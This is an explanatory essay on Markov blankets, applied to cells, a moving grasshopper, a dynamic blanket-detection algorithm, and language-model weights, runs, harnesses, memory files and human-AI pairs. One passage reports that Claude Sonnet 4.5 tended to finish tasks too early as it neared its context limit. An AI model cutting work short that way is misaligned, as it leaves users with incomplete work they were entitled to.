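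The exact turnover time depends on the conditions. *Dictyostelium discoideum cells retain nutrients* gives about 45 minutes. Movement may explain part of the difference, since Tanaka, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017), in *Turnover and flow of the cell membrane for cell migration*, found that the turnover rate is closely related to how fast the cell crawls. When they bleached small patches of dyed membrane on fast-moving cells, the patches drifted towards the rear. The objection holds with either figure, because both are much shorter than the cell's life.

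Friston denied that a candle flame has a blanket because the flame loses its molecules too quickly. A cell also loses its molecules, though more slowly, so the same reasoning would count against it, which is particularly awkward for Friston. One could reply that the membrane's pattern of influences lasts for many seconds even as its molecules leave, which is long enough for the chemistry inside. This gives the cell a series of short-lived blankets, but something else has to explain why they all belong to the same cell.

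A better reply is to define the variables by what they do instead of what they are made of. The voltage across a cell's membrane, for example, can be a single variable for the cell's whole life, even as molecules come and go. The commentary allows for this but points out that we must identify the cell's organisation amid the turnover before we can ask how its parts depend on one another. Even measuring the voltage across the membrane for an hour requires keeping track of where the membrane is.

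The commentary also objects that a blanket leaves out how the membrane depends on the cell's own activity for repair. Van Es and Kirchhoff include this kind of loop in their definition of autonomy.

### The grasshopper problem

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, posted an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no fixed set of variables can follow an agent that decides where to go based on what it senses.

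*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the problem of a moving boundary with a grasshopper that may jump left or right, depending on some stimulus. The variables in the model are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. A blanket is a fixed set of these regions, so we have to choose the set before we know which way the grasshopper will jump. If we include both landing places, one will contain only air, but if we include neither, we lose the grasshopper as soon as it jumps.

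A Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, which covers both of the grasshopper's possible jumps, so observing which way it jumped doesn't help us find its boundary. Rocks that stay put and planets on predictable orbits don't have this problem, because we can list in advance the regions they will occupy. The problem arises for things that react to their surroundings, which includes almost everything we would want to call an agent. One way out, consistent with Eisenstat's argument, is to start with a model that has a variable for the grasshopper itself, wherever it is, but then we don't need a blanket to find it.

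John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. He said a blanket can be any quantity we can calculate from the model's original variables, not just a set of those variables, as long as it makes one part of the world independent of another. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is such a quantity. It is fixed in advance, but the regions we calculate it from depend on whether the grasshopper jumps left or right.

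Demski accepted this and added a note that the original argument had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model of the underlying physics. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the idea doesn't specify where the agent is.

A boundary that includes only the grasshopper's skin temperature leaks. Just after the grasshopper jumps to the left, the state of its muscles carries information about which blade of grass is now bending, and its skin temperature does not screen this off. For the independence to hold, the boundary must also include the grasshopper's position, or enough of its history to work the position out.

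Demski's remaining worry is that a quantity calculated from many regions has no causal arrows of its own. In a network of fixed variables, the arrows show which parts of a boundary carry influence inward and which carry it outward, and the division into sensory and active states depends on this. But we could reduce the amount of light that reaches the grasshopper's skin by switching off a lamp or by moving the grasshopper into the shade, and these would have different effects on what happens next. So we can't give a single answer about what happens when less light reaches the skin without saying how the light was reduced.

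Another participant in the discussion suggested building a second, coarser causal model on top of the physical one, and requiring every intervention in the coarse model to correspond to interventions in the physical one. This would give the boundary real inputs and outputs. But the correspondence has to be checked for each system, and more than one coarse model might pass.

### An algorithm that lets the labels change

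Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's 2025 paper on dynamic blanket detection offers a practical method for finding boundaries that move or exchange material. Their algorithm estimates from data which parts of a system belong to the boundary at each moment, so the user does not have to draw it.

Allowing the boundary to move makes the search much harder. If any of the 70 insides of the thermometer chain could follow any other, there would be 70¹⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁸) possible histories over ten successive moments. Beck and Ramstead admit that blankets are far too common to pick out objects by themselves, and that picking them out requires a principle from outside the theory. They look for the labelling that gives the simplest good description of the whole system.

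The data are measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles. At each moment, every element has the label "environment", "boundary" or "inside". The algorithm also uses a few hidden summary variables for each of the three parts.

1. It assumes that the summary variables for the inside and the environment affect each other only through those for the boundary.
2. It lets an element's label change over time, but not directly between "inside" and "environment". An element has to pass through the boundary, as a molecule does when it enters a cell.
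3. It uses the current summary variables to estimate which label best explains each element's measurements.
4. It uses those labels to re-estimate the summary variables, then adjusts the rules for how everything changes, and repeats.

Beck and Ramstead tested the method on four simulated systems. They ran it at least ten times on each system, with 50 rounds of training per run, and reported the run with the best score for explaining the data simply.

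| System | Main result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock into one another | Swinging balls are the object, and still balls are the environment | Another common solution makes the still balls the boundary |
| A burning fuse | The flame is the object, with a boundary at its front and back | In some runs, the burned part of the fuse is the object |
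| The Lorenz attractor, a point that loops chaotically around two centres | The point is the object near one centre and the environment near the other | The labels mark phases of one point's motion |
| A cell-like cluster of particles | Five objects, which include two stages of the membrane and two of the nucleus | Eight particles keep switching between objects |

For the cradle, an older method that used fixed labels and the forces between the balls always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new method groups the balls that move together, as a person watching would. In its most common solution, a ball is in the boundary only while it is briefly moving fast during a collision, so most of the time the boundary is empty.

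The fuse example addresses turnover. A flame burns new material at every moment, yet the algorithm followed it along the fuse and stopped labelling it as an object when it went out. So on this definition a flame does have a blanket, contrary to what Friston said in 2013. This removes the awkward contrast with cells, but only by giving blankets to flames and other travelling waves too.

In the fuse, the summary variable for the environment best tracked the flame's position, while the variable for the inside mostly followed the release of heat. This fits poorly with the idea that the inside of a blanket keeps track of the outside. Beck and Ramstead take the result as a reason not to centre every model on the agent.

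The algorithm also shows how Wentworth's suggestion could work in practice, since the estimated labels supply the missing information about where the object is, but only for data already collected. Beck and Ramstead warn that this version is unreliable for prediction. It assumes that the summary variables change linearly, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as extra noise. It also assumes that labels change independently of what the object is doing, so without new data it quickly loses track of which elements belong where.

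The user no longer draws the boundary, but still chooses the measurements, the maximum number of objects, the number of summary variables and the number of "roles", the different ways elements with the same label can behave. These choices can affect what counts as one thing. The fuse's environment needed more than one role because burned and unburned fuse behave differently. For the cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects, with one role for each object's boundary and one for its inside, to bias the algorithm towards compact objects. The algorithm then labelled the membrane as one object while it was simple and as another after it had grown rotating, tail-like structures. With more roles, it might have given the membrane the same label throughout.

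## Do a language model's weights, a single run of it and its harness each have a blanket?

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm has to estimate from data which parts of a system belong together. A language-model agent is easier to analyse because engineers built it and can list what influences what. We can apply Pearl's rule to that list, but we still have to choose what counts as inside. The obvious candidates are the weights (the numbers that training fixes), a single run of the model, and the harness, which is the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and stores its memory.

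There appears to be no published analysis of a harness's Markov blanket, so the graph and conclusions below are new applications of the standard definition. Only the facts about how these systems work come from the literature.

### One graph for the whole system

Pakniyat (2026) applies control theory to language models and describes a language-model agent as three processes that run at different speeds. The fastest passes numbers from layer to layer inside the network. The second produces one token, a word or piece of a word, each time the last layer finishes. The slowest is tool use. When the tokens form a tool call, the model stops generating, an outside program runs, and its result joins the context, the text the model receives.

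The graph below covers one turn of this loop. To keep it small, we treat everything the model writes in a turn as a single token. "Stored state" means whatever the harness keeps from one turn to the next, such as the transcript, memory files and a task plan.

| Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training |
| Context | Stored state |
| Activations (the numbers computed inside the network) | Weights, context |
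| Token | Activations, sampling noise |
| Tool call | Token, stored state |
| Tool result | Tool call, surroundings |
| Next stored state | Stored state, token, tool result |
| Next surroundings | Surroundings, tool call |

Sampling noise is the random draw that picks one token from the probabilities the network assigns. The tool call depends on the stored state because a harness can block a call that its permissions don't allow. A user's message enters the same way as a tool result.

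### Weights that never change

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Whether frozen weights count as a variable depends on who is doing the calculation. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* illustrates the general point with a teacher who writes 57 on the back of a blackboard. The teacher knows the number, but the students know only that it lies between 1 and 100, so each of them gives 57 a probability of 1/100.

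For someone who knows the weights, they are a constant. A constant is independent of everything, so its Markov boundary is the empty set. The empty set satisfies the definition but doesn't separate the weights from anything, so frozen, known weights have no blanket of their own in any useful sense.

The weights are a variable with a blanket for someone who doesn't know their values. Their parent in the graph is training, their children are the activations of every run, and the other parents of those activations are the contexts. The blanket consists of all three, with the contexts and activations spread across all the computers that run the model. Once training is over, the weights affect what happens in a run but nothing in a run affects them, so nothing acts as a sensory state any longer.

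During training the weights really do change. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, receives a reward for each answer, and has its weights adjusted accordingly. Take the weights at every stage as the inside. If the adjustments depend only on the prompts, answers and rewards, the history of those three things screens off the weights from the outside world. Prompts and rewards are the sensory states, and answers are the active states. This is a path blanket of the kind that active inference asks for, with influence running both ways. (In ordinary pretraining on a fixed collection of text, the text changes the weights but the weights don't change the text, so only the inward half is at work.)

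The closest formal work is about agents that keep learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, describe an agent as a small program running inside a larger computation that also simulates its environment. The agent receives inputs, produces outputs and updates an internal state, which they compare to the parameters of a learning system. They define the agent's boundary as the part of the surroundings that, together with the internal state, determines the next internal state. If we freeze the parameters, their current values alone determine their next values, so this boundary is empty too.

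Their definition also depends on how far ahead we look. In the Game of Life, a square's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, but its state two steps ahead depends on a wider ring of squares.

### A single run passes too easily

If the inside is the activations in one turn, their parents are the weights and the context, their child is the token, and the token's other parent is the sampling noise. Pearl's rule therefore gives the blanket {weights, context, token, sampling noise}.

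This blanket is larger than it needs to be. The activations are a fixed function of the weights and the context, so once we know those two, the token and the noise give us no more information about the activations. The boundary is therefore {weights, context}, or just {context} for someone who already knows the weights.

The run has a blanket, but only trivially, because nothing inside it can vary once we fix the boundary. A pocket calculator's inner workings pass the test in the same way once we know its circuits and which keys someone pressed. In the thermometer chain, the readings inside still varied after we fixed the boundary, and their independence from the readings outside was a real fact about the rod.

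The result is even less informative if the model always chooses the most probable token, which removes the sampling noise. If no tool results arrive either, the weights and opening prompt determine the whole run. Pakniyat proves that such a run must eventually repeat itself forever, because a context window of limited length can hold only finitely many different texts. Demski's post of Eisenstat's argument, *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, mentions this limiting case in a footnote: if we know the value of every variable, all variables are trivially independent of each other, and any set of them is a Markov blanket.

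The test gives no reason to choose the complete set of activations over a part of it. Each layer of the network is computed from the one before, so with known weights any layer screens off the later layers from the earlier ones. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model that Pakniyat uses as an example, has 12 layers. We could place the boundary after any of the first 11 and treat the remaining layers as the inside, which gives nested insides like those on the rod.

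### The transcript or the cache

A run can also have more than one minimal boundary. To avoid repeating calculations for every token, the software saves some activations from earlier tokens in a key-value cache. It then needs only the cache and the newest token to compute the next activations. Pakniyat proves that in exact arithmetic this gives the same answer as processing the whole transcript again.

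If the inside is the next set of activations and we know the weights, either {transcript} or {cache, newest token} can be the boundary, and we can't remove anything from either. These two boundaries are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit displays on the second thermometer. The theorem that guarantees a single boundary doesn't apply, because some combinations of transcript and cache are impossible. The harness's stored state is a third option, since the context is computed from it.

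These boundaries are minimal in the sense that every variable in them is needed, but they differ greatly in size. A full-length GPT-2-small transcript has 1,024 tokens, while the corresponding cache contains about 19 million numbers, based on Pakniyat's figures for the model.

Two practical details can break the tie, and the first is rounding. Chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on how they group the calculations. If the software works from the cache, the cache contains small errors that can't be worked out from the transcript. The transcript then no longer quite screens off the cache, so the boundary has to be the cache and the newest token. Noise in the wire between a sensor and a controller has the same effect.

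The second detail, deletion, can make a much larger difference. Suppose the software drops the oldest tokens to save space but keeps the cached activations of the rest. The network computed those activations while the deleted text was still in the context, so they can carry information about it that the shortened transcript lacks. Pakniyat's proof covers adding tokens to a transcript, not removing them.

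### Copies that share weights

Thousands of runs can use the same weights at once without exchanging messages. These runs are still statistically linked for anyone unsure about the weights.

Suppose a company offers one of two versions of a model, and a customer thinks each is equally likely. On a particular question, the first version answers "yes" 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The customer starts two separate runs and asks both the question. Before seeing any answers, the customer should expect the second run to say "yes" with a probability of 50%. If the first run says "yes", the probability that this is the first version rises to 90%, so the probability that the second run will say "yes" becomes

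$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If the customer knew that this was the first version, the probability would be 90% regardless of the first run's output. The weights play the same role here as the alarm did for John's and Mary's phone calls.

The activations are even more closely linked. If both runs receive the same context, their activations are identical apart from rounding, so anyone who inspected one set would know the other. A boundary around one run that contains the context but not the weights therefore leaves that run's activations strongly dependent on the other's. Adding the weights to the boundary removes this dependence, but the same weights then belong to the boundary of every run of the model.

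This doesn't make the copies a single agent. Their answers are correlated because they have a common cause, and neither affects the other. If someone forced the first run to say "yes" regardless of its weights, the probability that the second says "yes" would stay at 50%. The correlation also weakens as the customer learns which version is running. After five runs that all say "yes", the customer is almost certain, and a sixth answer hardly changes what to expect from a seventh.

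Someone who has downloaded a model has every number in it but usually can't predict its answer to a hard question without running it. For that person, one copy's answer can still be good evidence about another's, even when the weights are public. Standard probability theory misses this because it assumes that anyone who knows the weights also knows everything that follows from them. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, list this assumption, called logical omniscience, among the problems that critics find in formal theories of agents.

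### What a harness does

The harness is the most interesting of the three candidates because its internal states have a history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) introduces OpenAI's Codex as a software agent that works on the user's own machine. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) summarises the harness as a loop that takes input from a user and has the model produce either a tool call or a reply. The harness also manages the context, partly to reuse cached work.

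Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a different layout for Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. The harness, which calls Claude, runs separately from the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent's code executes. A session connects the two. It is a log of every model call, tool call and result, and Anthropic can use it to reconstruct a whole run. Entries can be added to the log but not changed or removed.

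According to *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, the harness chooses at each step which skills and memories enter the context, and the model has to work out anything else from scratch. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes memory as persistent state outside the model that an agent can write, update and retrieve, including across sessions. A harness with memory files can therefore use something it stored last month, even though the weights haven't changed and last month's activations no longer exist.

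### The blanket around a harness

Suppose the inside is everything from the stored state to the token in every turn, including the model, whose weights are known. Its parents outside this set are the tool results and user messages, and its children are the tool calls and replies to the user. The blanket is therefore the history of these parents and children, with the parents as sensory states and the children as active states.

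Much of what the model writes is not part of the harness's boundary. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which describes agents that operate phones, separates the text a model generates from the command it contains. A fixed program called a parser extracts the command, and only the command acts on the phone. Most of the tokens, including the model's written reasoning, stay inside the harness, although they count as output for a single run. The context, which is on the sensory side of a run, is also inside the harness.

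The blanket has to be a path blanket, made up of the complete history of calls and results. Suppose that in turn 3 the model picks at random between "red" and "blue" as the name for a new file, and a tool call creates the file on a server. In turn 10 the harness makes only a call to get the time. That call and its result don't contain the file's name, but the harness's stored state and the server both do. Someone who knew only the present call and result could still learn about the harness's stored state by looking at the server, so the present call and result don't screen off the harness from the server. The complete history does, because it includes the call that created the file. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect the free energy principle to a theory of consciousness, likewise defines the separation by the paths of the sensory and active states.

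This leak is far larger than the one in the wall, where the outdoor temperature added almost nothing. A harness and its surroundings can each store an exact record of the same event for as long as both last.

A session log like Anthropic's stores the boundary's history in a single variable that is available at the present moment. If we count the log as part of the boundary, the blanket also holds at a single instant. But since anyone with the log can reconstruct the run, this independence is nearly as trivial as it was for the activations. The log also covers only one session, so if memory files persist from last week, we need last week's calls and results too.

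Some harnesses instead keep little of their past. *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for long engineering simulations, discards its list of messages at certain points and builds a new context from its instructions, the current step of the plan and an outline of the simulation model. The agent restarts from about 11,000 tokens each time, however far the run has progressed. After a reset, the discarded messages can influence the language model only through what the harness kept or through changes they led to in the surroundings.

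Screening off the past does not show that a summary is good. For example, a harness that erased everything at each reset would screen off the old messages perfectly but be useless.

Engineers also change these connections often. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that those assumptions can go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. A reset removes the direct route from old messages to the new context, so the graph for one version of a harness may not describe the next version.

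### Where do the memory files go?

Memory files may not be part of the agent. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, counts the files and running processes on the local machine as part of the agent's environment. The blanket depends on whether we count memory files as part of the agent and on how the harness reads them.

| Treatment of a memory file | Position of the file | Boundary |
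|---|---|---|
| Part of the harness | Inside | Tool calls, tool results and any edits by outsiders |
| Part of the environment, loaded straight into the context | Boundary | Tool calls, tool results and the file |
| Part of the environment, opened with a tool | Outside | Tool calls and tool results |

In the second row, we tried to put the file in the environment, but Pearl's rule places it in the boundary because it directly causes the context. To keep the file in the environment, the harness has to require the model to request it.

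Files that outsiders can edit are a leak. If a colleague or another program changes a memory file that we have counted as inside, the outside has affected the inside without going through a tool result. We can repair the blanket by counting each edit as a sensory state. An outsider who reads the file creates a leak in the other direction, and we would have to count the reading as an active state. (Users often edit an agent's memory themselves, which makes it harder to say that they are outside it.)

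If a file on the boundary can be written to by both sides and doesn't record who made each change, even its whole history doesn't separate them. Suppose a new line appears in the file. If we then learn that the harness didn't write it, we know that an outsider did. This is explaining away, the same effect that put the earthquake in the blanket of burglary. Recording who made each change would fix this by splitting the file into one variable that responds to the harness and another that responds to outsiders.

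The layout of the hardware matters only if it adds or removes connections like these. AI Engineer, which runs a developer conference, published notes on a 2026 talk about Managed Agents. According to the notes, the first design put the harness and the sandbox in one container, and the session was lost if either failed. Separating them made the service more robust, but it would not have moved the Markov blanket if the harness and the sandbox had only ever exchanged calls and results. If code in the shared container could change the harness's files, however, the separation removed an extra route into the harness.

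### Subagents, and a harness without its model

A harness can start subagents, which are model runs with their own contexts and tasks. MarkovSim, for example, has one that looks up software documentation for the main agent. Inside a subagent are its stored state, contexts, activations and tokens. Its boundary consists of the request it receives, the answer it returns, and any tool calls it makes and their results. The request and answer are internal to the harness as a whole, but the subagent's calls to the outside world are part of both boundaries.

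Subagents are a clear case of nested blankets if they communicate only through requests and answers. If two of them also write to the same notes file, they affect each other through it, so the file must be part of both boundaries.

We can also take only the harness's stored state as the inside. The context is then a child of the inside and the token is a parent, so the boundary is the history of contexts, tokens, tool calls and tool results. The model and its activations are outside. This is a natural way to describe a harness on someone's laptop that sends each request to a model in a distant data centre. Pearl's rule allows both this boundary and the previous one on the same graph.

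### Active-inference readings of language models

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) was an early paper to treat language models as active inference agents. Pezzulo and others had distinguished generative AI, which learns passively from data, from living things, which learn by acting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this difference is mostly one of degree. They treat a model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket, because people publish them, follow plans based on them and feed them into other software. The sensory states are the texts in the training set, which eventually reflect some of the model's effects on the world.

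What the model lacks, they argue, is a fast loop between the two. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what one model did found its way into training the next. They suggest three ways the loop could tighten, from the slowest to the fastest:

- A later model trains on text that an earlier one published.
- Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune its successors.
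- The model learns continuously as it is used.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves and could lead the models to change the world to match their own predictions. They argue by analogy and run no experiments to test these claims.

The account also mixes two things that could be inside the blanket, the weights and a run. When the sensory states are training texts, the inside is the weights, because training changes them. But Kulveit and colleagues also say that a deployed model's output becomes part of its own "sensory" state, because each token joins the text the model reads next. In that case, the sensory state is the context and the inside is a run. The distinction matters because a harness has since closed the loop between action and sensory input for the run but not for the weights. A tool result can return within seconds and change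 what the model does next, while the weights stay the same. The harness's memory does change from one session to the next.

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, apply active inference to that faster loop. Their agent has a belief about what the user wants and can ask a question, look something up or get on with the task. When the agent has no preference among the possible answers, it should ask if the question is expected to reduce its uncertainty by more than the question costs:

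$$I > \lambda c,$$

where $I$ is the expected information gain, $c$ is the cost in tokens or time, and $\lambda$ converts that cost into units of information. For example, suppose a user means one of eight files, all equally likely, and a question costs the equivalent of 0.6 bits. A question that splits the files into two groups of four gains one bit, so it is worth asking. Asking about one particular file gains only about 0.54 bits on average, so it isn't.

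Dutta and colleagues call this a design principle for the part of an AI agent that gathers context, and it works with any model. That puts active inference in the software around the model, not in the weights. The rule requires a belief, an estimate of what each question might reveal, and a measure of cost, but we can apply it without finding a Markov blanket.

*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-authored, does include a blanket. Its example is a self-driving car, not a language model, but it raises the same question about software that runs in several places. The car has a driving policy learned in training. A server at a nearby wireless base station keeps a model of the surrounding streets, using data from sensors in the area. If something surprising happens, such as a pedestrian crossing against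 the lights, the server works out which actions would reduce the surprise and sends the results to the car, which adjusts its driving.

Hashash and colleagues state that the network is the agent performing the inference, "on behalf of" the car. Yet they draw the Markov blanket for the car, with observations and actions separating the real world from beliefs about it. Those beliefs are on the server, so some of the car's internal states are at the base station. They add that the model of the world could be installed in the car instead, and that this choice wouldn't affect their results.

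That is mathematically consistent because Pearl's rule ignores where the hardware is, but it means we can't use the blanket to decide whether the agent is the car, the network or both. If we took only the car's own driving policy as the inside, the server's messages would be sensory states, and the server would be part of the outside world. In simulations of the pedestrian case, the method improved the efficiency of inference by more than 36% compared with two standard learning methods, which is evidence for the method but not for any particular boundary.

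Gardner and Baulin, who work at the Active Inference Institute, think this way of describing AI is misleading. They call language-model agents an "agentic facade", software that appears to have agency but depends on prompts for its goals. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. This standard is close to van Es and Kirchhoff's account of autonomy, and having a blanket is not enough to meet it. A harness that resumes a failed run from its log maintains itself to a small extent, but engineers wrote the recovery software, and the harness does nothing to keep its own servers running.

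## Can a person and an AI system share one blanket?

If we draw the boundary around a harness, the person using it is outside, and their messages are among the harness's sensory states. We could instead look for one boundary around both. A simple model of the pair can have an exact boundary, but a real pair is much harder to enclose because so much of what affects a person has nothing to do with the task.

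### How to join two agents

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, an engineering paper mainly about robots, gives a general way to combine agents that each have a blanket. It divides each agent's sensory states, active states and surroundings into parts that face inward, towards other members of the group, and parts that face outward. The inward-facing parts become internal to the group, and the outward-facing sensory and active states form the group's blanket.

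For example, suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI assistant to keep track of deliveries.

| States | Shopkeeper | Assistant's harness | Place in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Beliefs and plans | Stored state, contexts and tokens | Inside |
| Inward-facing sensory | Reading replies | Receiving messages | Inside |
| Inward-facing active | Typing messages | Sending replies | Inside |
| Shared surroundings | The chat window | The chat window | Inside |
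| Outward-facing sensory | Seeing the loading bay | Results from a tracking tool | Blanket |
| Outward-facing active | Signing for a delivery | Tool calls that place orders | Blanket |

A conversation between a person and an AI system crosses each one's blanket but is internal to the pair. This is the same idea as the ensemble blankets that Kirchhoff and colleagues describe in living things.

### Three conditions

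The paper lists three conditions, labelled E1 to E3, under which the group as a whole counts as an active inference agent.

E1, blanket-mediated coupling, requires that the members affect each other only through their blankets and their shared surroundings, so one member's internal states can't act directly on another's. A chat meets this condition because the shopkeeper's thoughts reach the harness only as typed words, and the model's activations reach the shopkeeper only as text on a screen.

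According to the paper, E1 ensures that the group has a blanket, but it restricts only how members affect each other. If the shopkeeper and the assistant share a spreadsheet that a supplier can edit, the supplier can bypass the pair's blanket, just as an outsider who edits a memory file can bypass the blanket of a harness. So we must also require that nothing outside the group acts directly on the shared surroundings.

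E2, timescale separation, requires each member's own inference to run faster than the exchange between members. The fast details then average out, and a few slowly changing variables can describe the group. A shopkeeper who messages an assistant every few minutes probably meets this condition, since the assistant replies in seconds and the shopkeeper has usually decided what to ask before typing. The condition fails if the shopkeeper spends a week deciding whether to change supplier and exchanges dozens of messages with the assistant in that time. It may also fail for software that completes a person's sentences, because the suggestions arrive while the person is still thinking.

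Waade and colleagues built their voting group without E2. The group and its members worked on the same timescale, but the researchers could still fit a model to the group's behaviour. Failing E2 therefore makes a simple description less certain, but it doesn't remove the blanket.

E3 is a collective steady state, meaning that the probability of finding the group in each possible state stays the same over time. A single session fails this condition because the transcript grows throughout, from an almost empty context to a finished task. A pair that handles similar deliveries every week for a year comes closer, at least until the developer replaces the model.

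Failing E3 may not rule out a shared blanket either. Waade and colleagues point out that path-based versions of the free energy principle don't need a steady state. A session could therefore have a path blanket, but the argument in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that the group acts to reduce its surprisal would not apply to that session.

### A leak of 0.041 bits

A small example shows how adding the person can close a leak. Let $W$ be 1 if a delivery has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, with equal probability. The tracking tool's report $T$ is correct with probability 0.9. The shopkeeper glances at the loading bay, and their view $P$ is correct with probability 0.95. Errors in $T$ and $P$ are independent. The shopkeeper tells the assistant what they saw, and the harness writes one entry $M$ to the assistant's memory, which copies $T$ with probability 0.8 and $P$ with probability 0.2.

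First, take the harness's memory as the inside and the tool's report as the whole boundary. If this were a blanket, the memory entry would add nothing about the delivery once we knew the report. Suppose the tool reports that the delivery has arrived, so $T = 1$. The probability that the memory entry is also 1 depends on whether the tool is right:

$$P(M{=}1 \mid T{=}1, W{=}1) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.99,$$
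$$P(M{=}1 \mid T{=}1, W{=}0) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.81.$$

Since these differ, the entry carries information about the delivery. The entry conflicts with the tool only 2.8% of the time, but when it does, the probability that the tool is right falls from 90% to about 32%.

Mutual information measures the average size of this effect in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Write $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty in an event of probability $p$. Averaged over both cases, the memory entry matches the report with probability $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.972$, so

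$$I(M; W \mid T) = h(0.972) - \big[0.9\,h(0.99) + 0.1\,h(0.81)\big] \approx 0.184 - 0.143 = 0.041 \text{ bits}.$$

The answer is the same when the tool reports 0. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the delivery remain after the tool's report, and the memory entry removes about 9% of that.

Now put the shopkeeper inside too, so that the boundary consists of the tool's report and what the shopkeeper sees. If $T = 1$ and $P = 0$, the memory entry is 1 with probability 0.8 whether or not the delivery has arrived. If $T$ and $P$ agree, the entry matches both of them. Either way it says nothing more about the delivery, so

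$$I(M; W \mid T, P) = 0,$$

and the boundary around the pair is exact.

That doesn't make the pair a better candidate than the harness. The harness leaked because we left one of its inputs, the shopkeeper's message, out of its boundary. If we include the message, the harness also has an exact boundary. If the shopkeeper sometimes mistypes, this boundary differs from the pair's because it includes the message as typed. The pair's boundary includes what the shopkeeper saw, and the message is internal to the pair. Both boundaries completely screen off the memory from the delivery, so they are nested blankets like the ones in the thermometer chain.

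### What breaks the pair's boundary

Suppose a colleague also checks the loading bay, is right 95% of the time, and messages the assistant directly. The memory entry now copies the tool with probability 0.8, the shopkeeper with probability 0.1 and the colleague with probability 0.1. Given the tool's report and what the shopkeeper saw, the entry carries about 0.003 bits of additional information about the delivery. The leak is small because those two sources already provide most of the information the colleague could.

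We can close this leak by adding the colleague's message to the boundary. We would also have to add messages from everyone else who can write to the assistant, and inputs from other software, such as a calendar that updates itself or a second AI agent that shares the same memory. This is tedious but possible for the harness, since engineers can list and record its inputs.

Nobody has such a list for the shopkeeper. They might hear on the radio that a strike has closed the port, and trust the tracking tool less for the rest of the day. They might be short with the assistant because they slept badly. Both affect what the shopkeeper types, and both are connected to the world outside the pair. If the whole shopkeeper is inside, the boundary has to include everything they see, hear and do, most of which has nothing to do with deliveries, so it is roughly the shopkeeper's own boundary plus a few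 tool calls.

If we put only the shopkeeper's thoughts about deliveries inside the blanket, the rest of the shopkeeper would be outside, and the tiredness or worry that affects those thoughts would have to be on the boundary. The boundary would then run through the shopkeeper's head, where we have no good way to measure it.

A boundary that starts with the session also leaves out earlier events, as it does for a harness with old memory files. If the shopkeeper and a supplier both remember a discount they agreed on last year, conditioning on a record of the session may not make their memories independent. The shopkeeper's memory is also harder to inspect than a file.

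### Is one session long enough?

Some accounts of blankets place no lower limit on how long one must last. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead want their method to cover things that appear and vanish, such as lightning bolts. A two-hour session with an AI system is very long by comparison. But they don't think a blanket is enough to pick out an object, so they wouldn't infer from a blanket alone that the session had produced an agent.

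Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025), in *From Representation to Enactment*, discuss the closer case of a translator working with dictionaries and translation software. They argue that when a translator becomes closely coupled with a tool, a larger blanket forms around both, and that this blanket can contract again once the translator closes the tool.

Their account is inconsistent about how quickly the boundary shifts. At one point it shifts in real time with the translator's attention, but elsewhere it shifts only after a sustained change in how the translator works. The second version is easier to defend, because on the first, anything the translator needed to glance at could briefly become part of their mind. The second version still allows a boundary to form within one session, as long as the translator keeps relying on the tool.

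Carl and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the conditional independence that a blanket requires. They also say that a blanket describes the edge of a system that someone has already specified, and doesn't determine which tools belong to that system. They use other tests to decide that, including some from the debate about whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. One test is whether the person would have to reorganise their work if they lost the tool. The assistant would fail this test if a shopkeeper could just as easily check the tracking website, but it might pass if the shopkeeper had built the whole week's ordering around it.

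Duration alone seems a poor test of agency. An adult mayfly may live for only a day, but biologists don't consider it less of an organism. More importantly, the mayfly's body keeps itself going while it lives, whereas the shopkeeper and the assistant do little to keep their partnership going, and closing the chat window harms neither of them. *A Matter of Time* bases agency on a system's organisation, so on that view the pair isn't an agent however long it lasts. But if being an agent only requires choosing actions in pursuit of a goal, the pair could be an agent for an afternoon.

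### Can researchers infer the boundary from data?

Researchers in human-computer interaction disagree about where the person ends and the computer begins. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, suggest using Markov blankets to locate that boundary. They first model the full interaction as two agents, the user and the computer, with separate blankets. Each agent is part of the other's environment.

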